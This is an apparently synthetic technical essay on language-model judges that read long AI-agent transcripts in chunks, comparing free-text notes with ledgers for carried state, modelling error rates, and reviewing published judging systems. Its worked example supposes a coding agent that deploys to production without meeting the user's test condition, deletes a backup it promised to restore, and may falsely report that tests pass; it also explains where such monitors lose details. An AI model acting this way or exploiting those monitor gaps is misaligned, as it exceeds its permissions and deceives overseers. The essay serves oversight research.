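# State ledgers and free-text notes for language-model judges that read agent transcripts in chunks

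## Judging a long transcript in pieces and carrying state forward

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading what they return. Its transcript is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. People who test or supervise agents read transcripts to learn whether the agent did the task, what went wrong, and whether it did anything unauthorized. Agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so a second language model, the judge, often reads them and returns a verdict.

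A long transcript may have to go to the judge in chunks, one per call. For later chunks, the judge needs to know what happened in earlier ones, such as which files exist, what values the agent has set, what it is allowed to do and what it has promised. The carried state is everything passed from one call to the next. It can be a free-text note, which is prose with no fixed fields, or a ledger, which keeps separate entries under named fields such as item, value, status and source step. A judge can also use a mix of the two. Notes and ledgers may behave differently when an early entry is wrong or when a detail is lost in shortening the record.

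### What a transcript contains, and why judges read it in chunks

*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, defines a transcript as the combined list of user utterances, assistant utterances, tool calls and tool outputs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several partners, adds error codes, timestamps, events such as file operations and network requests, and the model's reasoning where it is available. Judges do not always receive all of this. Inspect Scout, an open-source library for running judges over transcripts, leaves out system messages by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, and its users can also leave out reasoning or tool output. A judge on the default setting does not receive any rules for the agent that the operator put in the system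 message.

The context window is the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a model can process in one call. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts it at about 256,000 tokens or more for many frontier models. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, tested models with windows from 32,768 tokens to just over a million. Many transcripts fit in a 256,000-token window. Of the 1,170 agent runs in *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of scientific ideation tasks, 29.7% exceed 128,000 tokens, and the longest has 255,865. Other transcripts are far too long for any of these windows. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed a single run of an AI research task that generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated to sub-agents.

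Some published figures are larger still, but they can overstate how much a judge has to read. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports cumulative inputs of millions to hundreds of millions of tokens per software task. Most of that total is the same context, which the surrounding program resends with every call, whereas a judge needs to read each message only once.

A transcript that fits in a judge's context window may still be too long to judge well. In their 2026 preprint *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that current frontier models miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to split long transcripts because judges often struggle with them, for instance when counting.

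An alternative to chunking is to shorten the transcript. When a run is too long, *AMA-Bench* keeps the beginning and the end and discards the middle, which is simple but would lose a permission that the user gave halfway through. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a deterministic program to shorten the run to a fixed number of characters. The program compacts tool results and removes repetition, while trying to keep the order of steps and any evidence of failure. The judge then gets one input, so no state needs to pass between calls. How much of the run survives depends on its length relative to the character limit.

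A judge can also read a transcript in chunks without carrying anything forward. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes how Scout does this. Scout splits an overlong conversation into segments that fit within 80% of the judge's context window, asks the judge the same question about each segment independently, and combines the answers. By default, the combined answer to a yes-or-no question is yes if the judge answered yes for any segment. Meridian Labs added this automatic segmentation in March 2026 (Meridian Labs, 2026). *Running Scout Scans*, a guide from METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, explains how to run Scout's scanners for reward hacking and unsafe tool use across many evaluations.

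Scanning each chunk independently works for anything that is clear from a single chunk, such as a tool timeout, but some questions need the full context. Dubois and colleagues give inconsistency across a conversation as an example. They also decided against chunking in their worked example, a scanner for refusals, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

### The general form

Carried state is meant to close that gap. Call number k takes the chunk B_k and the state m_{k-1} that the previous call left behind, and it returns a verdict v_k and a new state m_k:

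(v_k, m_k) = f(B_k, m_{k-1}), with m_0 empty.

The notation adapts an equation from *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), which presents STITCH, a method for selecting training data from agent transcripts. In one step of STITCH, a language-model judge scores the parts of each chunk and writes m_k, a short summary for the next call. Scout's independent scans are the special case in which m_k is always empty. If m_k instead held every earlier chunk word for word, the input would again be too long for the judge. Any useful carried state therefore keeps only part of what the earlier chunks contain.

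It helps to split f into a judge g, which produces the verdict, and a writer h, which produces the state. The third verdict is then

v_3 = g(B_3, h(B_2, h(B_1, m_0))).

The third judge's information about chunk 1 has passed through the writer twice, once after chunk 1 and again after chunk 2. If the writer drops a detail either time, the third judge can't recover it by reading chunk 3 more carefully.

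When judges carry state forward, each call must wait for the one before it, whereas independent scans can run in parallel. The first judge also rules on chunk 1 without seeing what happened later, and seeing it can change the ruling. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) took actions from runs that later succeeded and showed each action to six judge models, once with the transcript up to that action and once with the whole transcript, with outcome labels masked. The judges could give the same action a higher score when they saw the whole transcript.

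### Four kinds of state

A coding agent's later steps depend on earlier ones in several ways, and four kinds of state cover most of them.

File state covers which files exist, where they are, and whether the agent has changed them. When the agent later overwrites or deletes a file, the judge has to decide whether another copy survives. Variables are names with current values, such as a port number, a working directory or an environment setting. The judge has to decide whether a later command relies on the current value or an outdated one.

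Permissions cover what the agent may do, who allowed it, how often, and under what conditions. The judge must decide whether the agent had permission from someone with the authority to give it when it took a particular action. An open commitment is something the agent has promised to do but has not yet done. At every later chunk, the judge must check whether the agent has kept the promise, can still keep it, or has made that impossible.

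Files and variables are easier to carry forward correctly than permissions and commitments, because a later tool result may expose a mistake about them. For example, a directory listing may show that a file is gone, or a server may answer on another port. Permissions and commitments exist only in words, so if the carried state omits one, nothing in later chunks will alert the judge unless the user or the agent happens to repeat it.

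### A worked example

A coding agent works on a web service with a staging copy, where developers try out changes, and a production copy, which customers use. The agent's transcript has 90 steps, and the judge reads them 30 at a time.

In chunk 1 the user tells the agent that it may edit only staging (step 1). The agent moves config.yml to a backup, config.yml.bak (step 8), promises to restore it before finishing (step 9), and sets the staging port to 8081 (step 17). In chunk 2 the user allows one production deployment if the tests pass (step 44). The agent does other work for the rest of the chunk and runs no tests. In chunk 3 the agent deploys to production (step 71) and deletes the backup (step 76). It neither runs tests nor restores config.yml anywhere in that chunk.

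Read alone, chunk 3 looks like an ordinary deployment followed by cleanup, so a judge with empty state has no reason to flag it. A judge given only the rule from chunk 1 would flag the deployment for the wrong reason, because the user has since allowed one on a condition. The correct finding is that the agent deployed without meeting that condition and destroyed the only copy of a file it had promised to put back.

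Carried state after chunk 2, as a free-text note, might read:

> The agent may edit staging only. It moved config.yml to config.yml.bak and promised to restore it before finishing. The staging port is now 8081. The user has allowed one production deployment if the tests pass.

As a ledger it might look like this:

| Kind | Item | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | config.yml | at config.yml.bak, no other copy | still in backup | step 8, tool result |
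| Variable | staging port | 8081 | current | step 17, tool result |
| Permission | edits | staging only | in force | step 1, user |
| Permission | production deployment | one, if the tests pass | unused; no test run so far | step 44, user |
| Commitment | restore config.yml | before finishing | open | step 9, agent |

The note records that the deployment depended on the tests, so the third judge looks for a test run in chunk 3 and finds none. But the tests might have run in chunk 2, after the user's message. The note doesn't record whether they did, so the judge must either guess or return "unclear". The judge has the same problem with the deletion, because deleting the backup would be harmless if the agent had restored config.yml in chunk 2. The ledger's status column settles both points, so the third judge can report an unauthorised deployment and a broken promise and name the steps that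 support each finding.

This shows only a limited advantage for ledgers, because one more sentence in the note ("No tests have run yet, and config.yml is still in backup") would let the judge reach the same verdicts. The status field prompts the writer for an answer on every item, while prose can omit one without leaving a visible gap. But a ledger can also do worse than the note. If its schema, the list of fields and entry types it allows, gave permissions only the values "allowed" and "forbidden", the writer would enter production deployment as allowed, the condition would be lost, and the third judge would clear the deployment. Copying the user's sentence into a note would have preserved the condition.

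The port shows what a variable entry is for, although it plays no part in either fault. If the agent tested staging on port 8080 in chunk 3, a judge would need to know about step 17 to tell that the test used the wrong port.

### Four design choices

The note and the ledger above differ in more than format, since only the ledger gives source steps. A builder could have produced either one with a model or, in part, with a program. The builder has four choices to make, and each can be made independently of the others.

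The carried state can be written as prose, as fields, or as something in between. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a since-archived recipe for customer-service agents, has a model write a summary of at most 200 words under fixed headings such as "Steps Tried & Results" and "Current Status & Blockers". The model must mark uncertain facts as UNVERIFIED and note when newer information has superseded older. The layout resembles a ledger, but the model writes every entry as free text.

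A program can also write the ledger. *BEAGLE* (2026), which simulates students learning to code, runs a Python script over each trace before the judge reads it. The script produces a "Forensic Fact Sheet" with details such as exact repetition counts, which language models have trouble tracking across a long input. Pilditch and colleagues' package does some of its analysis in the same way, using programs rather than a model to extract operator messages and human decisions to approve a tool call. In the staging example, a program could record the move of config.yml and the new port from the commands and their results, as well as a permission that the user gave by pressing an approval button. It would have a hard time with "if the tests pass" in a chat message, or with a promise, because people and agents phrase these in too many ways. It therefore seems natural to use a program for files and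 variables and a model for permissions and commitments.

The update rule determines what happens to old entries when a new chunk arrives. The writer can either rewrite the whole state each time or amend it, adding or changing only what the new chunk affects. Inspect, UK AISI's framework for running agents, does something close to amending. When a long history needs shortening for a second time, it keeps the existing summary and summarises only what came after it. Rewriting can introduce errors into any old entry. In the example, a careless rewrite after chunk 2 could merge the two permissions into "the agent may work on staging and production", although the user never allowed edits to production. Amending leaves the staging rule unchanged and adds a line below it, but a wrong port from chunk 1 will also stay in the ledger until something prompts the writer to correct it.

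A source pointer links an entry to the step that supports it. Scout numbers messages continuously across segments and resolves a judge's citations back to the original messages. Dubois and colleagues recommend that judges cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it does not, and citation helps to reduce such claims. The recommendation is based on experience, not a measured effect. Pointers also work in free-text notes, where "(step 44)" can go at the end of a sentence. A pointer is useful only to a reader who can follow it, so if the third judge receives chunk 3 and the state but cannot open step 44, the pointer can help a human reviewer afterwards but not the judge.

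Four choices with two options each give sixteen designs, and "note against ledger" could mean almost any pair of them. An experiment that compares prose rewritten by a model with entries that a program amends and labels with step numbers changes all four choices at once. Even a large difference in accuracy would then be weak evidence about the effect of format.

### Facts, claims and verdicts

Entries in any format also differ in their source. A tool-confirmed fact comes from a tool result, such as a successful command that moved config.yml and a listing that shows the backup. A claim comes from the agent's own statements, and a verdict is an earlier judge's conclusion.

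Suppose the agent had ended chunk 2 by writing "All tests pass" without having run any. If the writer enters "tests passed", it records a claim as a fact, and the third judge will clear the deployment. The entry "agent reports that tests pass; no tool result" would prompt the judge to look for evidence. Pilditch and colleagues make a similar distinction for delegated work. Their labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked for, which may differ from what the sub-agents did.

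Tool results also need some caution, because an agent can run a command that merely prints "tests passed", and those words then appear as tool output. User instructions are simpler. The user's message creates the permission, so the transcript is enough to establish that the user gave it. The same is true of a promise the agent makes, but "I have restored the file" is a claim about what happened and may be false.

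Earlier verdicts are the weakest of these supports. The first judge might have written "configuration handled safely", which was a fair reading of chunk 1 but became false at step 76. That verdict was also a model's prediction from partial evidence. Running the judge several times would not establish that it is correct, because agreement between repeated judgments shows only that they are stable, as Pilditch and colleagues point out. If the third judge counts "handled safely" as evidence, a mistake by the first judge enters the final result twice, once as v_1 and once through v_3. OpenAI's recipe warns that a bad fact in a summary can poison later behaviour, and the same risk applies to verdicts carried forward.

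## What arithmetic predicts about errors and omissions across chunks

A wrong entry in the carried state can keep causing wrong verdicts until something corrects it. A simple arithmetic model with assumed rates illustrates how much correction matters.

### How often an entry is wrong

Take one entry, such as "staging port: 8081", that is correct when the writer first records it. At each later chunk, a correct entry becomes wrong with probability p, perhaps because the writer miscopies it or misses a later change of port. If the entry is already wrong, the writer repairs it with probability r. Let w_k be the chance that the entry is wrong after k chunks. It will be wrong after the next chunk if it was wrong and the writer did not repair it, or if it was right and has just gone wrong:

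w_{k+1} = (1 − r) w_k + p (1 − w_k) = p + (1 − p − r) w_k, with w_0 = 0.

The chance levels off where new errors and repairs balance, at p/(p + r). Each chunk multiplies the remaining distance to that level by (1 − p − r), so after N chunks

w_N = p/(p + r) × (1 − (1 − p − r)^N).

This is the standard result for a two-state Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The textbook chapter *Discrete-time Markov chains* derives it from the same kind of recurrence.

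With p = 0.02 and N = 30, the entry ends up wrong about 45% of the time if r = 0, and about 9% if r = 0.2. With repair, 9% is also the long-run level, so a transcript of 300 chunks would be no worse. Without repair, as when nobody checks the state against the transcript, the chance of a wrong entry keeps climbing towards 1. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a paper on shortening the memory of language models, warns that an error made during shortening stays in the memory permanently.

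Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a similar model for agents, with a third state for irreversible failure. With their illustrative numbers, a 100-step run's chance of avoiding failure rises from about 0.1 to about 0.6 when the recovery rate increases from 0 to 0.25 per step.

### How many verdicts one error spoils

A repair does not change the verdicts that the judge has already returned. Suppose an entry goes wrong early, with M chunks left, and the judge consults it in a share c of them. The entry is still wrong at the j-th of those chunks if j − 1 chances to repair it have passed without success, which has probability (1 − r)^(j−1). The expected number of spoiled verdicts is therefore

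c × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + … + (1 − r)^(M−1)].

With c = 0.3 and 29 chunks left, the sum is 8.7 spoiled verdicts without repair and about 1.5 with r = 0.2. An unrepaired error would also spoil about 1.5 verdicts if it arose with five chunks left. The sum is pessimistic because it includes every verdict that uses the wrong entry, and a judge may still reach the right verdict on other grounds.

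| Repair rate r | Entry wrong after 30 chunks (p = 0.02) | Verdicts spoiled by one early error (c = 0.3, 29 chunks left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 8.7 |
| 0.02 | 35% | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 1.5 |

Raising the repair rate r from 0 to just 0.05 lowers the chance of a wrong entry about as much as halving p would. With p = 0.01 and no repair, that chance is 26%.

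### What raises the repair rate

An entry is repaired only if the current call contains evidence against it and the writer acts on that evidence. Later tool results rarely bear on permissions and commitments, so r is close to zero for those entries unless the judge rereads the original message.

Asking the writer to double-check its own state without new evidence is a poor substitute. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a well-known finding that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they correct themselves without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with a base accuracy of 66%, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with a base accuracy of 94%, corrected 16.7%. The strongest model's remaining errors may simply have been harder to correct. Still, a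 better writer could lower p without raising r.

Evidence against an error isn't enough to get it corrected either. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures probably understate how often agents repair errors, because the sample excludes runs that succeeded after a repair.

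*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) included successful runs and found that agents recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors in computer-use and web tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on multi-turn tool tasks and found that it later recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps. Both figures count recoveries over whole runs. If the 18.74% were spread evenly over ten later steps, r would be only about 0.02 per step. A judge also can't retry an action and see what happens, as an agent can, so r = 0.2 may be optimistic for a judge that never looks back at earlier chunks.

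Neither formula has a term for format. Putting 8081 in a column headed "Value" changes neither p nor r by itself. A source pointer can raise r, but only if someone follows it. Suppose a program gives the writer the source steps for a randomly chosen quarter of the entries at each chunk, and the writer catches four out of five errors among them. Then r = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for every entry, including permissions. The same scheme works for a free-text note with pointers, although a program can find the pointers more easily in their own column.

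Fields can also help a program check entries. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), who work for xmemory, a developer of this kind of memory system, point out that software can detect a missing required field. In their example, a model fills in 20 fields with a 97% chance of getting each one right, so the whole record is correct 54% of the time. A second attempt at every field that fails a check raises this to 98%. This assumes the check catches every wrong value. A format check would reject "staging" as a port number but would accept 8080 in place of 8081.

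### Omissions and rewriting

A dropped detail is harder to repair than a wrong one, because it leaves no entry to check and no pointer to follow. Suppose the writer rewrites the whole state after every chunk, and a given detail has a 0.97 probability of surviving each rewrite. Its probability of surviving 20 rewrites is 0.97^20, or about 0.54. If the writer records the detail once and leaves it alone, the 3% risk applies only once. This protection depends on the update rule, whatever the format, so a free-text note has it if the writer only adds new sentences, and a ledger lacks it if a model rewrites the whole thing after every chunk.

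Leaving entries alone can also let errors persist, though. In *ConCise*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a method for multi-step question answering that adds one conclusion per round and never rewrites earlier ones. They describe this as giving up the ability to correct conclusions in exchange for fidelity. In one case, the model had to say which of two film directors died first. It recorded in the first round that it could not tell, repeated this in later rounds despite new evidence, and got the answer wrong. The version that kept the full history got it right.

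The error model gives a rough rule for this choice. With p = 0.02 and r = 0.2, a state that the writer keeps revising settles at 9% wrong, however good the first version was. If the fact itself does not change, a frozen entry keeps its initial error rate, so freezing is better in the long run when that rate is below 9%. A writer that amends an entry only when it has evidence could avoid most of the risk of corrupting correct entries and of keeping wrong ones.

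Lost details tend to stay lost because reworking a record cannot add information about the thing it describes, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If the writer builds the second state from the first, and chunk 2 contains no new evidence about a fact from chunk 1, the second state cannot hold more information about that fact than the first did. Yan and colleagues apply the theorem to repeated summaries, assuming likewise that later rounds do not retrieve the same facts again. In the staging example, a lost port number can return to the state if the server later answers on 8081, because that is new evidence. If the state loses "if the tests pass", later updates cannot recover it unless someone repeats those words or the judge re-reads step 44.

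The theorem rules out a gain in information, but it allows a rewrite to lose nothing, since a writer can copy a sentence word for word. It therefore doesn't establish Yan and colleagues' conclusion that early facts decay steadily under rewriting. Attard (2026), in *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems*, gives two conditions for a geometric rate of loss. Each stage must depend only on the one before, and each must shrink the information by at least a fixed factor. The 0.54 above comes from the assumed 0.97, which the theorem doesn't supply.

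### Random loss and schema loss

Rewriting loses details partly at random, so two runs of the writer may drop different ones. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that models' errors on the most important words tend to differ from sample to sample, so a majority vote over several samples recovers much of the lost accuracy. If omissions were fully independent, two runs would both drop a given detail in fewer than one case in a thousand, and comparing their outputs would reveal most omissions.

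A closed schema, one with no free-text field for anything else, loses the same kind of detail every time. If permissions can only be "allowed" or "forbidden", running the writer again will not recover the condition on the production deployment. In 100 transcripts where the user sets such a condition early on and 20 updates follow, a note that the writer rewrites at each update would still contain the condition in about 54. A ledger with a field for conditions, which the writer fills in once, would contain it in about 97, and a ledger with the closed schema would contain it in none.

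Petrov and colleagues present selectivity as a strength of schemas, because a schema defines in advance what the writer may ignore. This works well if the schema's designer foresaw what the judge would need. A reviewer can also notice a missing field in the schema before any transcript arrives, whereas random omissions only show up afterwards.

A ledger beats a rewritten note only if its schema covers enough of the important details. If a share u of those details fits the schema, and the writer records each of those once, the ledger keeps 0.97u of the important details. The note keeps 0.54 of them after 20 rewrites, so the ledger is ahead when u is above about 56%. In the three-chunk example, a detail from chunk 1 passes through the writer only twice before the third verdict, so the note keeps 0.94 and the ledger is ahead only when u is above 97%. A narrow schema therefore compares less well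 with a rewritten note on short transcripts. A note that the writer only amends keeps 0.97 at any length and has no schema to exclude details, so in this model the ledger never beats it.

### Where the assumptions fail

The arithmetic assumes errors are independent, but one error can lead to another. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Harder tasks may account for part of that gap. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed almost perfect for short sequences and then collapsed faster than independent errors would predict. If wrong entries make further errors more likely, an estimate of p from short transcripts will be too low for long ones.

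When errors are dependent, the model can also underestimate how often the whole state is correct. If each of 20 entries is independently wrong 9% of the time, the whole state is correct in about 15% of transcripts. If the entries always went wrong together, it would be correct in 91%. The average number of wrong entries is the same in both cases.

The assumption of constant rates is just as doubtful. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents left nearly half of all errors unrepaired. When they did recover, they typically took two or three steps, but some recoveries took as many as 78. If agents repaired errors at a constant rate with a median of two steps, fewer than one error in a thousand would remain unrepaired after 20 steps. Some errors came too late in a run for the agent to fix, but the pattern also suggests that agents fix some kinds of error quickly and others hardly ever.

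An average repair rate makes the state look safer than it is when some entries are repaired less often than others. Suppose the repair rate r is 0.4 for half the entries and 0 for the other half, so the average is still 0.2. After 30 chunks, 25% of entries are wrong, compared with 9% if r were 0.2 for every entry, and one early error spoils 4.7 verdicts on average instead of 1.5. The entries that are never repaired could easily be the ones about permissions and commitments, with files and variables in the other half.

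Some details are also more likely to survive than others. Yan and colleagues found that numbers, timestamps and lists degrade more easily than other content, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes repeated summaries drifting towards a generic history that fails on edge cases. If half the details always survive and each of the others has a 0.94 probability of surviving each rewrite, 65% remain after 20 rewrites, more than the model's 54%. But only 29% of the fragile half remain, and that half probably includes port numbers and conditions.

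A size limit can also cause losses all at once. *MemAgent* (2025) describes a failure in which a language model reading a long text in pieces added a crucial fact to the end of a memory that was already full, and the fact was cut off. Recording an entry once does not protect it from being cut off, so the estimated losses are too low for a state near its size limit.

The formulas also count every entry and every spoiled verdict equally. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that reliability over long contexts depends on a handful of decision points, such as the deployment condition and the backup in the staging example. The formulas overestimate the harm if the writer takes more care over such entries, and underestimate it if the decisive details are qualifications that a summary easily drops. The judge may need the deployment condition in only one chunk of 30. Losing it would then add at most one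 spoiled verdict to the count, but that verdict would be the one on the unauthorised deployment.

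## What existing judging systems carry between steps, and what their tests found

STITCH, the data-selection method from *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, judges coding agents' runs in chunks and carries state from one chunk to the next. It keeps the high-scoring parts for fine-tuning.

### A summary that passes from chunk to chunk

Before any chunking, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) discards unpromising runs based on features such as the number of tool calls, the share that succeeded and the number of tokens the agent used. The remaining runs go to a language-model judge.

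STITCH first has to decide where each chunk ends. If a chunk ended between a command and its output, one call would see an action without a result and the next would see a result without an action. STITCH therefore marks each step as a safe or unsafe place to cut. A step that completes a tool result is safe, as is a new user instruction, but a step with a tool call still pending is not. A chunk ends at the first safe step after it has reached a minimum length L_min. If it reaches a maximum length L_max without finding one, it ends there anyway. Let t_{k−1} be the last step of the previous chunk, and A_k the set of safe steps at least L_min steps later. Then

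t_k = min(A_k ∪ {t_{k−1} + L_max}).

With limits of 25 and 35 steps, for example, a first chunk that has a tool call at step 25 and its result at step 26 would end at step 26. This keeps neighbouring steps together, but the judge still needs the carried state to connect a promise at step 9 with the agent breaking it at step 76.

The map step is the call that scores a chunk and writes the summary m_k. Each scored segment has a start and end step, a description of what the agent was doing, and a quality score from 1 to 10. The paper specifies no fields for the summary, so the summary is a free-text note.

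In the reduce step, a final call reads the segments from all chunks and evaluates the run as a whole, including whether the agent had a coherent strategy, completed the task or got stuck in loops. This call doesn't receive the state summaries, so a fact in a summary can affect the final evaluation only if it has already changed a segment's description or score.

That could matter in the staging example. Suppose the summary carries "one production deployment, if the tests pass" into chunk 3. The judge gives the deployment 2 out of 10, but describes the segment only as "deploys to production". The final call then receives a low score with nothing to show whether the agent broke the condition or wrote clumsy code.

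The list of segments is close to a ledger. It has fixed fields, its entries point to steps, and each chunk adds entries without changing earlier ones. But the entries are verdicts on the agent's work, so the list includes facts such as the current port or a file's location only if the judge puts them in a description. Later map calls also don't read the list.

STITCH trained four models on the selected data and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from real projects. It compared its method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which usually trains on whole successful runs.

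| Model | Before fine-tuning | Rejection sampling | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (230B) | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7 (355B) | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

STITCH beat rejection sampling by 9 points on the smallest model and by 3 to 5.4 points on the others. On a set of 128 Java issues, MiniMax M2.5, running in the team's own agent program, reached 43.75% with STITCH and 38.28% with rejection sampling.

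These results are for the whole filter. Compared with rejection sampling, STITCH adds the statistical screening, the safe splits, the segment scores, the carried summary, and a training rule that ignores tokens the judge considered low in value. It can also keep a good segment from a run that was poor overall. The published comparisons test all of these together, and none removes only the carried summary, so the summary might account for much of the 9-point gain or none of it.

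As a first check, the same judge could rescore the same chunks with m_{k−1} always empty, which requires no model training. If hardly any segment scores changed, the summary could not have contributed much to the result.

Even a clear benefit in this setting might not carry over to judges that look for misconduct, because mistakes matter less in a data filter. If a faulty summary leads STITCH to reject a good segment, the training set is only slightly smaller, but a similar fault could make a safety judge miss an unauthorised deployment.

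### A memory of earlier verdicts

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested memory in a judge more directly. Its judge was designed with eight modules, for tasks such as mapping a project's files, reading them, searching the code and deciding whether the project met a requirement. The judge assessed coding agents that had attempted 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving a trained model in a particular folder. Three experts assessed the same requirements separately, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The judge's agreement rate is the share of requirements on which it matched that consensus.

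The team added the modules one at a time while judging a single agent, OpenHands. With only the module that answers whether a requirement is met, agreement was 65.03%. Adding the modules that map the project, read files and locate the relevant ones raised it to 90.44%. Code search lowered it to 86.06%. Retrieval from the agent's transcript raised it to 90.16%, then planning lowered it to 88.52% and memory to 87.97%.

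These percentages fit a total of 366 requirements, one more than the paper's own count. On that total, matches fall from 324 to 322 at the last step. This difference could easily be chance. Even if memory changed only two verdicts, both for the worse, two random changes would go in the same direction half the time.

The drop from adding memory may have been larger, depending on which version Zhuge and colleagues compared it with. They write that they removed any module that caused a significant drop before adding the next one, but they don't make clear whether they removed planning, which reduced matches by six. If they did, the right baseline for memory is 90.16%, and memory reduced matches by eight. That drop would be hard to attribute to chance if only those eight verdicts changed. But if memory changed 20 verdicts, 14 for the worse and 6 for the better, a split at least that uneven would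 occur by chance about 12% of the time.

The paper offers two explanations for the result. In the appendix, the team suspects that once the judge had found an earlier requirement met, it was too ready to accept later ones connected to it. The main text says that errors in earlier judgments could lead to a chain of errors. The first problem can arise even when the earlier verdict is right. For example, a judge that correctly finds that the agent loaded the data may still be too generous about the chart made from it. Checking old verdicts more carefully would help with a chain of errors but not with this bias. The agreement rate can't distinguish between the two explanations, but it would help to know whether the judge with memory wrongly accepted more requirements or wrongly rejected more.

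The memory module stored earlier judgments, not facts about files, variables, permissions or promises. The result is therefore mainly a reason to be wary of carrying verdicts forward, and much weaker evidence against carrying facts.

The judge also had little need for a memory, because the agents' projects contained only hundreds of lines of code. Zhuge and colleagues note that this code typically fit in a model's context, and the judge could reread the files for every requirement. A chunk judge reading chunk 3 can't go back to chunk 1, so it could gain more from a memory, but it would also be less likely to notice errors in it.

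The way the experts judged the requirements may have made memory even less useful. Many requirements depend on earlier ones, as a chart of results depends on a trained model. But in the first round, two of the experts ignored such prerequisites, and the third assumed that a minimal version of any missing prerequisite existed. If the consensus followed the same approach, the judge's verdict on the model would have been little help in judging the chart.

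The team had more success with retrieval. For each requirement, this module searches the agent's transcript for the most recent steps in which the agent ran, loaded or saved the relevant files, and reports any errors that occurred. It made almost no difference with OpenHands, where agreement went from 90.44% to 90.16%. With two other agents, agreement rose when the judge had the transcript, from 88.52% to 92.07% for MetaGPT and from 83.88% to 86.61% for GPT-Pilot. The team tested memory only on OpenHands, so its effect on judging the other two agents is unknown.

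This kind of retrieval produces something like a file entry in a ledger, but the judge builds the entry on demand from the original steps, so an early mistake can't persist. However, it requires the full transcript to remain available and the judge to search for the right things. A search for config.yml would find the step where the agent moved the file, but the judge has no reason to search for a condition on the production deployment without some sign that one exists.

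The team also tried shortening GPT-Pilot's transcripts before retrieval. Agreement stayed at 86.61% when they cut the beginning but fell to 82.51% when they cut the end, which is lower than with no retrieval. They explain that the later part of a transcript typically has the most information about the project's final state. Cutting the beginning suits requirements about a finished product, but it would be risky for permissions, since users often set the rules at the start.

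*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory result as cautionary, citing limited benefit and possible error propagation. An earlier version of the survey presented the same system as an example of how memory supports evaluation across steps, without mentioning the component test in that discussion. The cautious reading is the better one, although Zhuge and colleagues hypothesized error propagation and didn't test it separately. Models have also changed a great deal since 2024, so the test can't show how a current judge would use the same memory.

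### Judges that do not see their earlier verdicts

*Counsel* has its judges assess each of an agent's model calls separately, without seeing their earlier assessments. For each call, the judge receives the transcript up to that point, the tools available to the agent and the agent's new output, but nothing that happened later. The team chose this setup to match live monitoring, where a judge has to respond before the run is over.

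The judge rereads the original early steps at each new step, so it can't lose details to a summary. Assessing all 90 steps of the staging example this way would require reading 4,095 steps in total, compared with 90 for a judge that reads each chunk once. The method also stops working when the transcript outgrows the context window. Because its judge sees the earlier steps, *Counsel* doesn't show how well a judge does when it sees only one chunk.

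The judges' prompt instructs them to assume that if the agent says it will do something, it will do so in the next step, unless the run is ending. This is reasonable when later calls have the full transcript and can still read the promise. But if a chunk judge with no carried state followed the same instruction, it would let the agent's promise to restore config.yml pass in chunk 1, and later calls would have no record of the promise.

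The dataset also gives some idea of how many wrong verdicts a judge would pass on if it did carry its verdicts forward. Human annotators reviewed 1,131 steps that three judge configurations had flagged as errors, and they could read the whole run, including what happened after each flagged step.

| Judge | Flags | Right step, sound explanation | Right step, poor explanation | Should not have flagged |
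|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Between 13% and 41% of these flags were wrong, depending on the judge, so recording them in the state as facts that later calls can't change would be a poor choice even for the best judge. About a quarter of each judge's flags pointed to the right step but explained the error badly, and a later call would receive the bad explanation along with the correct location.

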